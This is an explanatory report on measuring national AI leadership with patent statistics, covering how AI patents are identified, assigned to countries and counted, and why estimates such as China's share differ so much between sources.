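# Measuring national AI leadership with patent indicators of specialisation, relatedness and complexity

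## What patents record and what the three indicators measure

Patent indicators are statistics compiled from patent records to compare the inventive activity of countries, regions or companies. Governments use them to judge an economy's technological strengths and, more recently, its position in artificial intelligence (AI). Specialisation indicators show which fields make up an unusually large share of a country's patents. Relatedness indicators show how close a field is to what the country already does, and complexity indicators estimate how hard a field is to master.

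One indicator would not be enough, because "leading in AI" can mean several things. Suppose country A files 10,000 AI patents a year out of a million patents in total, country B files 2,000 out of 50,000, and country C files 500 out of 25,000, mostly in fields where hardly any other country is strong. A has the most AI patents, B has the largest share of its patents in AI (4%, against 1% for A and 2% for C), and C is strong in the fields that other countries would find hardest to enter.

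*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) links AI patents worldwide to the companies that own them and describes an emerging "bipolar configuration" of AI knowledge production. Balland and Renda's *Mapping of Technology Specialisation, Complexity and Relatedness of the EU* (2026), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, applies all three kinds of indicator to 15 strategic technologies, using data on patents, scientific publications and venture capital from 2010 to 2025.

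A longer historical study by Matheus Leusin, Björn Jindra and Daniel Hain covers the United States, Japan, South Korea and China. It appeared first as a preprint, *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and then as a journal article, "Breaking in or breaking through?" (2025), which the University of Bremen's *New Publication* summarises. The data cover 1974 to 2018, so they include almost nothing on the large language models that now dominate the field.

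### The parts of a patent document

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years and only in the country that granted it. In return, the owner has to disclose how the invention works. The disclosure is what interests statisticians. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD (2009), in its *Patent Statistics Manual*, offices around the world ask for much the same information:

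- the inventors and their addresses
- the applicants, usually the inventors' employers, who will own the patent if the office grants it
- the dates of first filing, later filings, publication and grant
- one or more classification codes, which patent examiners assign to show the technologies involved
- citations of earlier patents and scientific literature
- a title, an abstract, a description, and the claims, which define what the patent legally protects

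The World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, explains patent records to newcomers in *Chapter 5 Datafields*. Its example is the front page of an application on synthetic genomes from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research centre. The institute first filed in the United States on 6 December 2005 and filed an international application 12 months later, which was published on 28 February 2008. One of the classification codes on the page, C07H21/04, shows that the invention concerns nucleic acids.

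The indicators use very little of this information. An inventor's address places the patent in a country, a date places it in a period, and the codes place it in one or more technological fields. In the online appendix to the 2025 article, *Paper The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, one invention is recorded as an application number, Japan, the fields of audio-visual technology and optics, and the year 2000. The record omits the owner's name and any sign of whether the invention was important. Researchers use titles and abstracts only at an earlier stage, to decide which patents concern AI. Citations serve other purposes. *Owning the Intelligence*, for example, uses them to model the spread of AI knowledge between countries.

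### Priority filings and families

The first application for an invention, anywhere in the world, is its priority filing. Under the Paris Convention of 1883, the applicant then has 12 months to file in other member countries and keep the original filing date. The later Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) lets applicants make one international application and delay the national procedures until 30 months after the priority filing. All the applications that protect the same invention form a patent family.

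One patent family can contain many documents. The synthetic genomes family contains nine applications and 15 published documents, because offices publish search reports and grants separately from applications. Counting documents would count that one invention 15 times. Leusin, Jindra and Hain, in *Breakthrough or break-in?*, a draft that came between the preprint and the article, therefore count priority filings, whether or not an office later granted the patent. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) also counts first filings, but only for families whose applicants sought protection outside their home office. Both rules are imperfect because some patents have more than one priority filing. WIPO notes that this seems particularly common in software, which makes it a problem for counting AI patents.

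The priority date is also the best available guide to when the inventive work was done, because it is the date closest to the research. However, offices normally publish an application 18 months after the priority date and keep its content secret until then. In December 2026, most applications first filed after about June 2025 are still unpublished, so a chart by priority date will fall in the most recent years even if inventors are filing more than ever. Counting only granted patents would lengthen the delay, since a grant usually takes two to eight years.

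### How the classification condenses into 35 fields

Most offices use the International Patent Classification (IPC), which divides technology into almost 70,000 groups, according to WIPO's guide to patent information. These groups are too fine for comparing countries, because most countries would have no patents in most of them. *Concept of a Technology Classification for Country Comparisons* (Schmoch, 2008) sorts the codes into 35 technological fields under five headings: electrical engineering, instruments, chemistry, mechanical engineering, and other fields, including furniture and civil engineering. The synthetic genomes code falls under organic fine chemistry, unless the same patent also carries a pharmaceutical code. WIPO's *IPC – Technology Concordance Table* (2008) links codes to fields, and WIPO updates it as the classification changes.

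Schmoch wanted fields that covered every code, overlapped little and did not differ too much in size. Very small fields would leave smaller countries with too few patents to analyse, and very large ones would combine dissimilar technologies. The total had to stay below 40 because too much detail would obscure the overall pattern, and because a country's results should fit into a single bar chart with readable letters, which Schmoch calls "a very pragmatic argument". The fields were still uneven in size. Computer technology, the largest, accounted for 6.4% of international applications with a 2005 priority date, and basic communication processes accounted for 0.9%.

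Many patents carry codes from more than one field. When Schmoch counted each patent in every field its codes belonged to, the double counting came to about 20%. This overlap inflates simple totals, but measures of relatedness depend on it, because patents with codes from two fields are the evidence that those fields are related.

AI is not one of the 35 fields. The European Patent Office (EPO) includes it under computer technology in its EPO Technology Dashboard for 2025, but VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* points out that AI spans several technological domains. A patent for a system that reads medical scans, for example, may carry codes for both computing and medical technology, so the 35 fields are good at showing where AI meets other industries. Schmoch considered separate fields for image processing, data recognition and speech analysis, but decided against them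 because they might be too small. As a result, the fields are poor at showing differences within computing, and a country that excels at speech recognition and one that excels at memory chips can both appear strong in "computer technology".

### The databases

This work usually uses PATSTAT, which the EPO compiles for statistical use. EPO's *Are you new to PATSTAT?* describes two parts. PATSTAT Global holds bibliographic data from patent offices around the world and legal events from more than 40 authorities, while PATSTAT EP Register follows European and PCT applications through their procedures. The EPO says PATSTAT contains more than 150 million patents from over 100 authorities. PATSTAT Global takes up around 459 gigabytes unzipped, in 28 tables, according to EPO's *PATSTAT 2026 Spring edition Release notes* (2026).

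The OECD's RegPat database covers patent applications to the EPO and under the PCT, according to the OECD's *Intellectual property statistics*. It uses the addresses of applicants and inventors to link these applications to more than 2,000 regions, by the OECD's count, so it suits comparisons between regions such as Bavaria and Catalonia. It leaves out inventions that applicants protected only at their own national office, so a country whose inventors mostly file at home will look smaller in RegPat than in PATSTAT.

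Leusin and colleagues identified 42,971 AI patents among the 29,935,041 priority filings in the spring 2019 edition of PATSTAT, or roughly one in 700. Because applications are published after an 18-month delay, that edition would lack many first filed in late 2017 and 2018, so the draft's most recent data are probably incomplete.

### How well patents stand for invention

Patents capture only part of what inventors do. The OECD cites a 1994 survey in which American firms reported applying for patents on 52% of their product inventions and 33% of their process inventions. Many firms preferred secrecy or getting to market first. The share of inventions patented also differs by field. In a 2006 survey of EPO applicants, it was about 70% in audio, video, media and electronics, and about 25% in biotechnology. A few patents are worth a great deal and many are worth little or nothing, but a simple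 count treats them all the same.

Comparing shares removes some of this distortion. If electronics firms everywhere patent heavily, electronics will be large in both the world total and each country's total, so no country will look specialised for that reason alone. Comparing shares does not correct for one country's laws, subsidies or business habits that favour patents in a particular field, or for changes over time. The OECD notes that some countries began to allow software patents they had previously excluded, which matters for any AI series that begins in 1974.

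### The reasoning behind specialisation, relatedness and complexity

The specialisation indicator comes from research on trade. In 1965 the economist Béla Balassa proposed using exports to infer what a country is good at producing, since not everything that makes it good can be observed directly. If cars make up 10% of a country's exports and 5% of the world's, the country has a "revealed" advantage in cars. Researchers make the same comparison with patents and call the result revealed technological advantage (RTA), treating a value of 1 or more as a specialisation. The comparison removes the effect of size, which helps when comparing South Korea with the United States, but it also lets a country score highly with very few patents.

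A country's AI patents can be compared with the world's in two ways. The first is to compare AI's share of all the country's patents with its share of all patents worldwide. The second is to take only AI patents and identify the fields that are unusually prominent among the country's, such as transport or medical technology. A country can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

Relatedness is based on the observation that countries build on what they know. Leusin and colleagues trace the concept to "absorptive capacity", the premise that a firm's ability to take in new knowledge depends on the related knowledge it already has. Breschi and co-authors developed a way to measure relatedness in 2003, while studying how firms spread across technologies. They treated two technologies as related when the same patents often carried codes for both, after adjusting for how often widely used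 technologies appear together in any case. For one portion of the patents behind the 2025 article, the appendix records 596,334 co-occurrences of computer technology with digital communication and 1,485 with food chemistry.

Hidalgo and co-authors extended the idea from firms to countries in 2007. Their "product space" is a network that links products that the same countries tend to export. Two products may be close together because they need similar technology, institutions, infrastructure or physical conditions, and the method does not need to identify which. Later researchers replaced products with technological fields and exports with patents. They expect a country to enter a field more easily when that field is close to its existing strengths. Tanner (2016), cited by Leusin and colleagues, found this even for fuel cells, a radical technology. Regions were more likely to develop the industry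 if they already specialised in a variety of related fields.

Relatedness is a tendency, though, and it can change over time. Once inventors have successfully combined two distant technologies, others are more likely to combine them again, which makes the two fields more related. AI is a good candidate for causing such changes because engineers can combine it with many other technologies.

Complexity measures how difficult a field is, regardless of how close it is to a country's present strengths. Hidalgo and Hausmann proposed in 2009 to estimate this from trade patterns rather than expert ratings. Few countries should be able to make a product that needs many different capabilities, and those that can should also be able to make many other things. A jet engine, for example, requires metallurgy, precision machining, combustion science and control systems, and a country missing any of them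 cannot build one. The same reasoning applies to patents if one counts the countries specialised in each field and the fields in which each country specialises. Fields that few countries master may also pay more, because fewer competitors can copy the work.

That last step is the least secure. A field can be rare because it is difficult, or because hardly anyone wants what it produces. Looking at what else its specialists can do helps distinguish the two, but patent counts don't directly measure difficulty or profit.

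In 2017, Petralia and co-authors combined these ideas in a study of countries' patents, and Leusin and colleagues cite the results as evidence that countries' technological paths depend heavily on existing capabilities. This creates a tension between relatedness and complexity for a government choosing where to invest. The fields a country could enter most easily are close to its present strengths, and if those strengths are simple, the nearby fields will often be simple too.

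## Deciding which patents are about AI

Researchers must decide which patents count as AI before they can calculate an indicator. Patent offices have no single official category for AI, so they search for keywords, select classification codes, combine the two, or train a classifier on examples. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, applied four methods to American patents and found that AI's share of those granted in 2019 ranged from about 3% under the narrowest definition to 17% under the broadest.

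### Keyword searches

In *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, Leusin, Jindra and Hain identified AI patents with a keyword search. They took 21 names of AI techniques from a scheme that WIPO published in 2019 and added synonyms from Wikipedia, for a total of 36 keywords. They counted a priority filing as AI if its title or abstract contained at least one keyword. They found 42,971 AI patents among about 30 million priority filings. More than half of the AI patents, 23,983, date from 2015 to 2018, so the indicators for the early decades are based on much less data.

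A keyword search takes little effort, and anyone with the list can repeat it, but it depends on how applicants describe their inventions. Some applicants may mention a neural network only in the claims or the description, which this search did not cover. Others describe what a system does without naming the technique. Hanming Fang, Xian Gu, Hanyin Yan and Wu Zhu give an example in *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The patent's abstract explains how to split web content into parts, label them and queue them for translation. It names no AI technique, so a search for technique names in abstracts would miss it. WIPO's scheme has separate categories for functions such as vision and language, but the 36 keywords come from its list of techniques.

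The search can also include patents that aren't about AI. The abstract of a pump patent, for example, may mention machine learning as one optional way of processing data. Other cases are borderline. Fang and colleagues also cite a patent for a controller that cools a computer processor using "fuzzy" rules, which allow for degrees between hot and cold. A search list that includes fuzzy logic would probably catch it, though few people today would call a cooling controller AI.

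Searching more text for more terms finds more of the AI patents that narrower searches miss, but it also picks up more patents that aren't about AI. Hötte and colleagues searched titles, abstracts, claims and full descriptions for more than 40 terms. These included "robot", "sensor network" and "decision making", all of which can appear in patents that have nothing to do with AI. Four terms ("machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition") would have been enough to find most of the patents.

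### Classification codes

Examiners assign classification codes, so a search by code does not depend on the applicant's vocabulary or language. The older American classification had a class for artificial intelligence and another for robots. Researchers now mostly use the IPC or the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), a more detailed scheme that the European and American patent offices jointly run.

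Classification codes lag behind technology. D'Alessandro (2025), in *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies*, argues that any fixed scheme will miss new subfields unless someone regularly updates it. But a search written for one version of the codes may not work on the next. Researchers at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had to rewrite their own searches from a few years earlier because the CPC's treatment of AI had changed so much.

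Selecting patents by code can also distort measures of specialisation. Suppose a researcher selects only patents with a computing code and then asks which fields AI belongs to. Every patent in the set will belong to computer technology because of how the set was chosen. If computer technology accounts for 6.4% of all patents, as it did in Schmoch's data, AI will look almost 16 times as concentrated in computing as patents in general, regardless of what AI inventors actually worked on.

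Comparing countries only on their AI patents does not solve the problem. Computing codes would appear on all of each country's AI patents and all of the world's, so every country would have an RTA of exactly 1 in computing. They would all count as specialised under the usual rule, and the indicator could not distinguish a country that designs AI chips from one that builds AI into tractors.

Leusin, Jindra and Hain avoided this problem by selecting patents by the words they contain and looking at their fields afterwards. The selection may still be slightly biased towards computing, because the WIPO techniques come from a classification of computing, and engineers in other industries may describe similar work in other terms.

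### Combining words and codes

WIPO's 2019 method uses both classification codes and keywords. Some codes and phrases are specific enough to qualify a patent on their own. Less specific words count only when the patent also has a suitable code. For example, "clustering" can mean finding groups in data or bacteria gathering on a surface, and a computing code makes the first meaning much more likely. WIPO wanted to cover AI techniques, the functions they perform and the industries that use them, and patent experts checked the method.

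WIPO's requirement for a classification code biases its set of patents towards computing. Its method filters for the physics section of the CPC, which includes computing. Hötte and colleagues found 95% of its patents in that section, compared with 66% for their keyword search, which had no such filter. The WIPO set is therefore poorly suited to measuring how far AI has spread beyond computing, because the filter excludes many of the patents that would show it.

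The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) also combines CPC groups with keywords and phrases. It covers generative AI. The OECD designed the procedure for choosing words and codes so that analysts can easily add new technologies.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. The best-known example is the Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset, which the USPTO published in 2021. It divides AI into eight technologies: machine learning, natural language processing, speech, vision, planning and control, knowledge processing, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by imitating natural selection.

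*The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a USPTO team identified AI patents. For each of eight AI technologies, the team collected a "seed" set of patents that four classification systems all assigned to that technology. It then drew an "anti-seed" set at random from patents that had no citation or family links to the seeds and generally had different classification codes. The team trained a neural network to use abstracts, claims and citations to tell the two sets apart. The network then scored every US patent document from 0 to 1 for each technology, and a document counted as an AI patent if it scored at least 0.5 for any of them.

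Precision and recall measure how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of the patents it labels as AI that are about AI, and recall is the share of all the AI patents that it finds. Suppose 100 patents in a collection of 1,000 are about AI, and a classifier labels 80 patents as AI, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 94%, but this overstates how well it identifies AI patents because most of the collection is easy to reject, and a classifier that labelled nothing as AI would still be 90% accurate.

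The original USPTO model had an accuracy of 87%, a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 37.5% on documents that patent examiners had labelled by hand and that were not in the training sets. Most of the patents it labelled as AI were not AI, and it missed most of the actual AI patents. The task was also hard for examiners, who scored 34.8% for precision and 81.6% for recall on the same kind of documents.

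For the 2023 update, the USPTO team switched to BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent text. It also added 1,147 examples, labelled by graduate students, that were hard for an earlier model to classify as AI or not. The update covers 15.4 million documents. Of the documents in both the old and new versions, 2.6 million are labelled as AI by at least one version, and the two versions disagree on 55% of these. When the team checked a sample of disagreements from 2019, the new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one.

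In a second, less encouraging check, three reviewers each read a different set of 100 documents that only the new version had labelled as AI. One reviewer agreed with 59% of the labels and another with 20%. Chance explains some of the gap because the sets differed, but Pairolero and colleagues point to a deeper problem. Many patents describe software that receives data and acts on it, and experts disagree on when such software counts as AI. A better model cannot resolve this, because the people who label its examples also disagree.

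### The classifier of Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu

Fang and colleagues started from another language model for patents, PatentSBERTa, and trained it on the USPTO's seed and anti-seed examples. They built a separate classifier for each of the eight technologies, training on 80% of the examples and testing on the other 20%. The classifier for machine learning, for instance, had 1,424 training examples, of which 285 were positive.

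Seven of the eight classifiers worked well. The classifier for evolutionary computation had only 128 training examples and found none of the six positive cases in the test, so Fang and colleagues dropped it. Overall precision was 97.0% and recall was 91.3%, which correspond to finding 449 of the 492 positive test cases and wrongly flagging 14 of the 1,973 negative ones. The lowest recall was 84%, for AI hardware, and the lowest precision was 91%, for vision.

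Fang and colleagues compare these figures with the original USPTO model's 40.5% and 37.5%, but the two models were tested on different kinds of documents. The USPTO model was tested on documents outside the seed and anti-seed sets, including many hard cases. The new classifier was tested on documents from the seed and anti-seed sets, and the USPTO had chosen the anti-seeds to be unlike AI. A closer comparison is with the updated USPTO models, which were tested on examples held back from their own training data, including some hard cases. The updated machine learning model averaged 83% precision and 94% recall, compared with the new classifier's 100% and 96% for machine learning. The new classifier still performs better, but by much less than the comparison with the original model suggests.

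Precision also depends on how common AI is in the collection. One in five test cases was positive. Suppose the classifier made errors at the same rates on 10,000 patents, of which only 100 were about AI. It would find 91 of the 100 and wrongly label about 70 of the other 9,900 as AI, so its precision would fall to about 57%.

Better evidence for the new classifier comes from the patents on which it and the USPTO dataset disagree. Fang and colleagues used the patents that both methods labelled as AI as a reference group. Patents labelled as AI only by the new classifier had closer citation links to this group than those labelled only by the USPTO. In most subfields, their vocabulary was also closer to the group's. This suggests that the new classifier is more accurate where the two differ, but the comparison doesn't measure how many real AI patents both miss.

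The classifier was trained on American patents, but Fang and colleagues also applied it to Chinese ones, using standardised English versions of the abstracts and claims. They report no precision or recall for China, but they show that the Chinese patents it labels as AI are closer to American AI patents, in both citations and vocabulary, than other Chinese patents are. The classifier is therefore probably finding real AI patents in China, but it could still be missing a larger share of them there than in the United States, which would distort any comparison between the two countries.

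It labels 876,668 American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 as AI, or about one in nine, whereas the 36-keyword search labelled about one in 700. The two cover different countries and years, but much of the gap must come from their definitions. The keyword search counts patents whose abstracts name a technique, while the other method counts patents that resemble any of seven broad kinds of technology.

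Other teams have changed the training examples or the categories. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* uses CPC codes to correct doubtful labels in the training data, and its models outperform the USPTO's. D'Alessandro started from 221 weighted phrases drawn from scientific papers on AI and trained one classifier for learning and symbolic systems and another for robotics and autonomous systems. Information and communication technology industries dominate the learning and symbolic patents, while heavy industry forms the core of the robotics and autonomous systems patents. A single "AI" category would mix the two groups in proportions that depend on the search.

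### How far the definitions agree

Hötte and colleagues compared four methods on American patents granted from 1990 to 2019: their keyword search, WIPO's combination of words and codes, the original USPTO classifier, and a science-citation method, which counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one scientific paper on AI. The table gives the results. Generality measures how widely the patents that cite AI patents are spread across technologies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

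| | Keywords | Science citations | WIPO | USPTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 54,145 | 178,004 | 158,652 | 595,047 |
| Growth, 2010–2019 | 377% | 91% | 302% | 107% |
| Generality | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| United States | 62% | 75% | 65% | 72% |
| Japan | 14% | 8% | 15% | 10% |
| Germany | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| South Korea | 4% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| China | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The four methods together labelled about 732,000 patents as AI, but only 10,062 of these (1.37%) were labelled by all four. No two methods shared more than about 20% of the patents they found between them. The overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. The keyword set is so small that the four-way overlap could not have exceeded about 7%, even if the other methods had found every patent in it. But fewer than one in five keyword patents were found by all three of the other methods, so the smallest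 set is not simply a core shared by all four.

The choice of method can change how fast AI patenting appears to grow. Between 2010 and 2019, it rose almost fivefold under the keyword search but only about doubled under the USPTO classifier. The keyword patents also had the highest generality, which fits the idea of AI as a general-purpose technology that many industries can use and build on. The USPTO patents had the lowest, even though that set was by far the largest.

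The United States ranks first and Japan second under every method, but the American share is about nine times Japan's with science citations and just over four times with keywords or WIPO's method. The ranking is less steady further down, where Germany is ahead of South Korea under three methods and level with it under WIPO's. All these figures come from patents granted in the United States, so they favour American inventors and probably understate China's share in particular.

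The methods also pick up patents from different industries, which affects measured specialisation within AI. Of the keyword patents, 31% have a code in the CPC section that covers industrial operations and transport, compared with 4% of the USPTO patents. Chemistry appears on 16% of the science-citation patents, compared with 1% of the WIPO patents. A country with many robot makers will therefore tend to do better under the keyword search, and one with a strong pharmaceutical industry will tend to do better under science citations.

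### Why a fixed word list ages

The 36 keywords come from a scheme published in 2019, before large language models became central to the field. The search will miss a recent patent application that describes, for example, "agents" that divide up a task and check one another's work with a "large language model", unless its title or abstract mentions one of the older techniques.

This can create a false trend. Suppose a country produces 1,000 AI patents in one period and 2,000 in the next, while the share that use a word on the list falls from 80% to 40%. The search finds 800 patents both times and shows no growth. The undercount would be largest for the countries that adopt new techniques fastest, so leading countries could appear to be behind.

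Adding new words helps, but some are ambiguous. "Agent" can also mean a cleaning agent or a drug. Requiring a computing classification code would remove most of those patents, but it would also bring back the problem with selecting by code. A longer phrase such as "software agent" would pick up fewer unrelated patents but miss more AI patents. Researchers need to apply the new list to the whole period, because switching lists partway through would look like a sudden change in invention.

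Classifiers also become outdated, since they learn from the patents of a particular time. For the 2023 update, the USPTO team added examples published from 2019 onwards, but enlarged most seed sets by only 10%. Hötte and colleagues, whose data end in 2019, warn that their comparison reflects how people defined AI before ChatGPT.

### Testing a ranking against a second definition

The most practical safeguard is to recalculate the ranking with a second definition of AI, keeping the patents, the years and the rule for assigning patents to countries the same. The second definition should work differently from the first. Two word lists tend to miss the same patents, so a classifier is a better check on a keyword search than another keyword search. If the classifier gives scores, as the USPTO's does, researchers can also raise or lower the cut-off and see whether any country changes position.

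If the order of the countries and the rough size of the gaps between them are the same under both methods, the choice of definition probably did not produce them. Otherwise, the next step is to find out why by reading, for each country, a random sample of the patents that only one method selected, and checking whether they are real AI inventions that the other method missed or false positives.

Errors in identifying AI patents can reverse a ranking of countries if they are more common in some countries than in others. Errors that are equally common everywhere do little harm, because they change every country's count in the same proportion. The true number of AI patents is the number a method finds, multiplied by its precision and divided by its recall. Suppose a search finds 1,000 AI patents in country A and 900 in country B, with a precision of 90% in both. If recall is 90% in A but 60%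 in B, perhaps because B's applicants use different terms, A actually has about 1,000 AI patents and B has 1,350.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate for each country. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen patents from a country's set and find that 80 are about AI, the true figure is probably within about eight percentage points of 80%. Recall is harder to estimate, because reviewers have to find patents that the search missed. They can find some by reading the patents that only a second search method found, but they will still miss any that both methods overlooked.

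## Assigning AI patents to countries and counting them

After identifying the AI patents, researchers have to decide which country each one belongs to and what counts as one patent. These decisions can affect the results as much as the definition of AI does. China's share of AI patents was 69.7% in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, but about 27.5% in Balland and Renda's CEPS study, which used RegPat data for 2010 to 2024. Both figures may be correct, because they cover different patents and different years.

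### Four ways to place a patent in a country

The inventor's address is the best guide to where people did the work. Counting by this address credits a country for the inventors who live there, even if a foreign company employs them. The main difficulty is that some patent offices have incomplete records of inventors. *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (Roberge, 2026) describes how the research firm Science-Metrix fills the gaps for an American government report. The firm first looks for the inventors in related applications at other offices. If it finds none, it uses the applicant's country, and if that is missing too, it assumes that the inventors live in the country of the patent office. In counts by inventor, some patents from offices with poor records are therefore assigned to the office's own country by default.

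The applicant's address shows where the companies and universities that will own the patents are registered. It can mislead when a multinational files through a subsidiary in a country where it does little research. The location of the parent company's headquarters avoids this problem and shows who ultimately controls the patent. DeepMind, for example, is a London AI laboratory owned by the American company Alphabet. An invention by its London researchers counts as British by inventor's address but American by parent company.

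A patent application can be assigned to the country where it was first filed. The office of first filing is easy to find and suggests which market the applicant most wanted to protect. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this rule and warns that the data do not show where inventors are based. For example, a Canadian company that files first in the United States adds to the American total. A first filing at the European Patent Office belongs to no single country, so the rule undercounts applications from countries whose companies often file there first.

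### Filings, families and grants

The simplest count uses applications or grants at one office, but this favours countries close to that office's market. Roberge notes that counts from the American office will make inventors from the United States, Canada and Mexico look stronger than those from Europe and Asia. Counting priority filings or patent families from many offices reduces this home advantage.

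Worldwide counts depend on what each office sends to the EPO for PATSTAT. Roberge reports that PATSTAT has no data from Indonesia and incomplete data from Malaysia and Singapore since 2020. Italy's records do not reliably show which patents its office granted, so Science-Metrix counts Italian applications instead, which overstates Italy's count.

Priority filings have another gap, which mainly affects the United States. Inventors there often begin with a provisional application, a cheap preliminary filing that secures an early date. PATSTAT may then hold only a stub for the priority filing, with an office and a date but no names, addresses or classification codes. According to Roberge, about 3 million of the 35 million families begin with such a stub. Dropping those families would understate American invention, so Science-Metrix uses the next full application in the family. A keyword search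 limited to priority filings would also miss these inventions, because stubs have no abstracts.

Researchers can also restrict the count to granted patents, PCT applications, or patent families with applications in several countries. Each restriction removes some weak patents but also changes which countries look strong.

### One patent under each rule

A hypothetical system that finds tumours in medical scans has two inventors, one living in Germany and the other in India. The applicant is an Irish subsidiary of an American company. The subsidiary files first at the EPO and then directly in the United States and China. The patent's codes fall into the fields of computer technology, medical technology and optics. All three offices have published the application, but only the American office has granted a patent.

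Whole counting gives every country involved a full patent. Fractional counting divides the patent between them, and can divide it between fields as well.

| Rule for location | Whole counting | Fractional counting | Fractional credit in each of the three fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors' addresses | Germany 1, India 1 | Germany 1/2, India 1/2 | Germany 1/6, India 1/6 |
| Applicant's address | Ireland 1 | Ireland 1 | Ireland 1/3 |
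| Parent company's seat | United States 1 | United States 1 | United States 1/3 |
| Office of first filing | EPO 1 (no country) | EPO 1 (no country) | EPO 1/3 (no country) |

The same patent can therefore count for Germany and India, for Ireland, for the United States, or for no country. If researchers count by inventor and use whole counting for both countries and fields, the patent produces six credits: three for Germany and three for India. The total falls to three if they divide the patent across countries but not fields, and to one if they divide it across both.

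The total also depends on the unit:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Applications at all offices | 3 |
| Priority filings | 1 |
| Families | 1 |
| Families published in at least two jurisdictions | 1 |
| PCT applications | 0 |
| Granted priority filings | 0 |
| Families with at least one grant | 1 |

RegPat would include this patent because the company applied to the EPO. If the company had filed only in China, the patent would still count as one priority filing and one family, but RegPat would leave it out.

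Whole counting measures how many inventions a country's residents helped to make. Fractional counting is better for calculating countries' shares, because the national totals add up to the world total. The two counts differ most for countries whose inventors often work with foreigners. A country that contributes one of the two inventors on each of 100 patents gets 100 under whole counting and 50 under fractional counting.

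Official sources also differ on national AI patent counts. *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026), from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, divides each patent among countries in proportion to where its inventors live. It credits India with 954 AI patents in 2024, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives about 530 for the same year. Both use PATSTAT data, but they define AI differently, so the counting rules may explain only part of the gap.

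### Tracing patents to their owners

*Owning the Intelligence* applies both the applicant rule and the parent-company rule to the same set of patents. It takes the AI Index's data on patents granted from 2010 to 2023 and matches them to applicants in ORBIS, a commercial database of companies. It then uses ORBIS ownership records to find each applicant's parent, which must hold at least 50.01% of the applicant.

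Assigning AI patents by the applicant's address gives China 220,463, the United States 80,371, South Korea 38,054, Japan 36,436 and Germany 6,971. Assigning them by the parent company's country instead changes the ranking only slightly, and China and the United States still dominate.

Counting by parent company could matter much more for a small country that hosts many foreign subsidiaries. Ireland accounts for about 7% of the European Union's 16,689 AI patents by applicant, or about 1,170. If American companies own many of the Irish applicants, those applicants' patents will be assigned to the United States when researchers count by parent.

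Multinationals make up 23% of the applicants but hold 56% of the patents. They average 20 patents each, compared with about five for purely national applicants. A few corporate decisions about where to register patents could therefore move many patents from one country to another.

ORBIS has no applicant information for about 17% of the AI patents, and a majority threshold misses investors who control a company with a smaller stake. The results can also depend on the date of the ownership records. If a foreign company buys a start-up, using current records will assign the start-up's old patents to the buyer's country, even though the start-up was independent when it made the inventions.

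### Why China's share varies so much

The AI Index counts granted patents in PATSTAT, including those that protect an invention only in China. In the 2025 edition, China's share of the 122,511 AI patents granted worldwide in 2023 is 69.7%. In the 2026 edition, which covers grants up to 2024, China's share rises to 74.2% of 131,121, and the American share is 12.1%.

RegPat, by contrast, leaves out inventions that applicants protected only at home, which can greatly reduce China's share. Suppose Chinese applicants make 700 of the world's 1,000 AI inventions and seek protection abroad for 10% of them, while applicants elsewhere make the other 300 and seek it for 60%. RegPat would then contain 70 Chinese inventions and 180 others, and China's share would fall from 70% to 28%.

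Across all technologies combined, Chinese applicants file mostly at home. In 2025, China's patent office received 1,774,890 invention applications of Chinese origin, according to China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*. Innovators in China filed about 1.9 million applications worldwide that year, according to *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, so well over 90% were domestic. The domestic share for American applicants in 2024 was about 54%, calculated from the totals in The Star's *China dominates global patent race with record filings* (2025).

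China's share of patent applications across all fields also drops when only international ones are counted. In 2025 it was about 49% of all applications but about 27% of PCT applications, with 73,718 of the 275,900 reported in OBWB's *PCT Filings Continue to Rise in 2025*. The American share rises from about 13% to 19%. China's general filing habits would therefore lead one to expect its low share in RegPat, even without any special weakness in AI.

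The years covered also explain some of the gap. China's share of AI grants was below 20% about a decade ago, so an average over many years will be lower than the latest figure. *Owning the Intelligence* adds up 14 years of the AI Index's patents and gives China about 53% of the total. The missing applicant information makes this figure approximate, but it suggests that the choice of years could account for more than a third of the difference between 69.7% and 27.5%. Most of the rest probably comes from RegPat's coverage. The two sources also identify AI patents differently, and RegPat contains applications while the AI Index counts grants.

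RegPat is also biased towards European applicants, because a German company that applies to the EPO is seeking protection in its home region, while a Chinese company is seeking it abroad. RegPat is a reasonable source for comparing inventions that applicants want to protect in Europe or internationally, but not for estimating a country's total output of AI inventions.

### Subsidies, targets and quality filters

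Governments can raise the number of patents without raising the number of inventions. Many local governments in China have paid applicants to file patents or set them filing targets. If the payment exceeds the cost of filing, an application can be worthwhile even when the invention has no commercial use. A target gives applicants a reason to split one invention into several patents. In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications that year and to phase out other patent subsidies by 2025.

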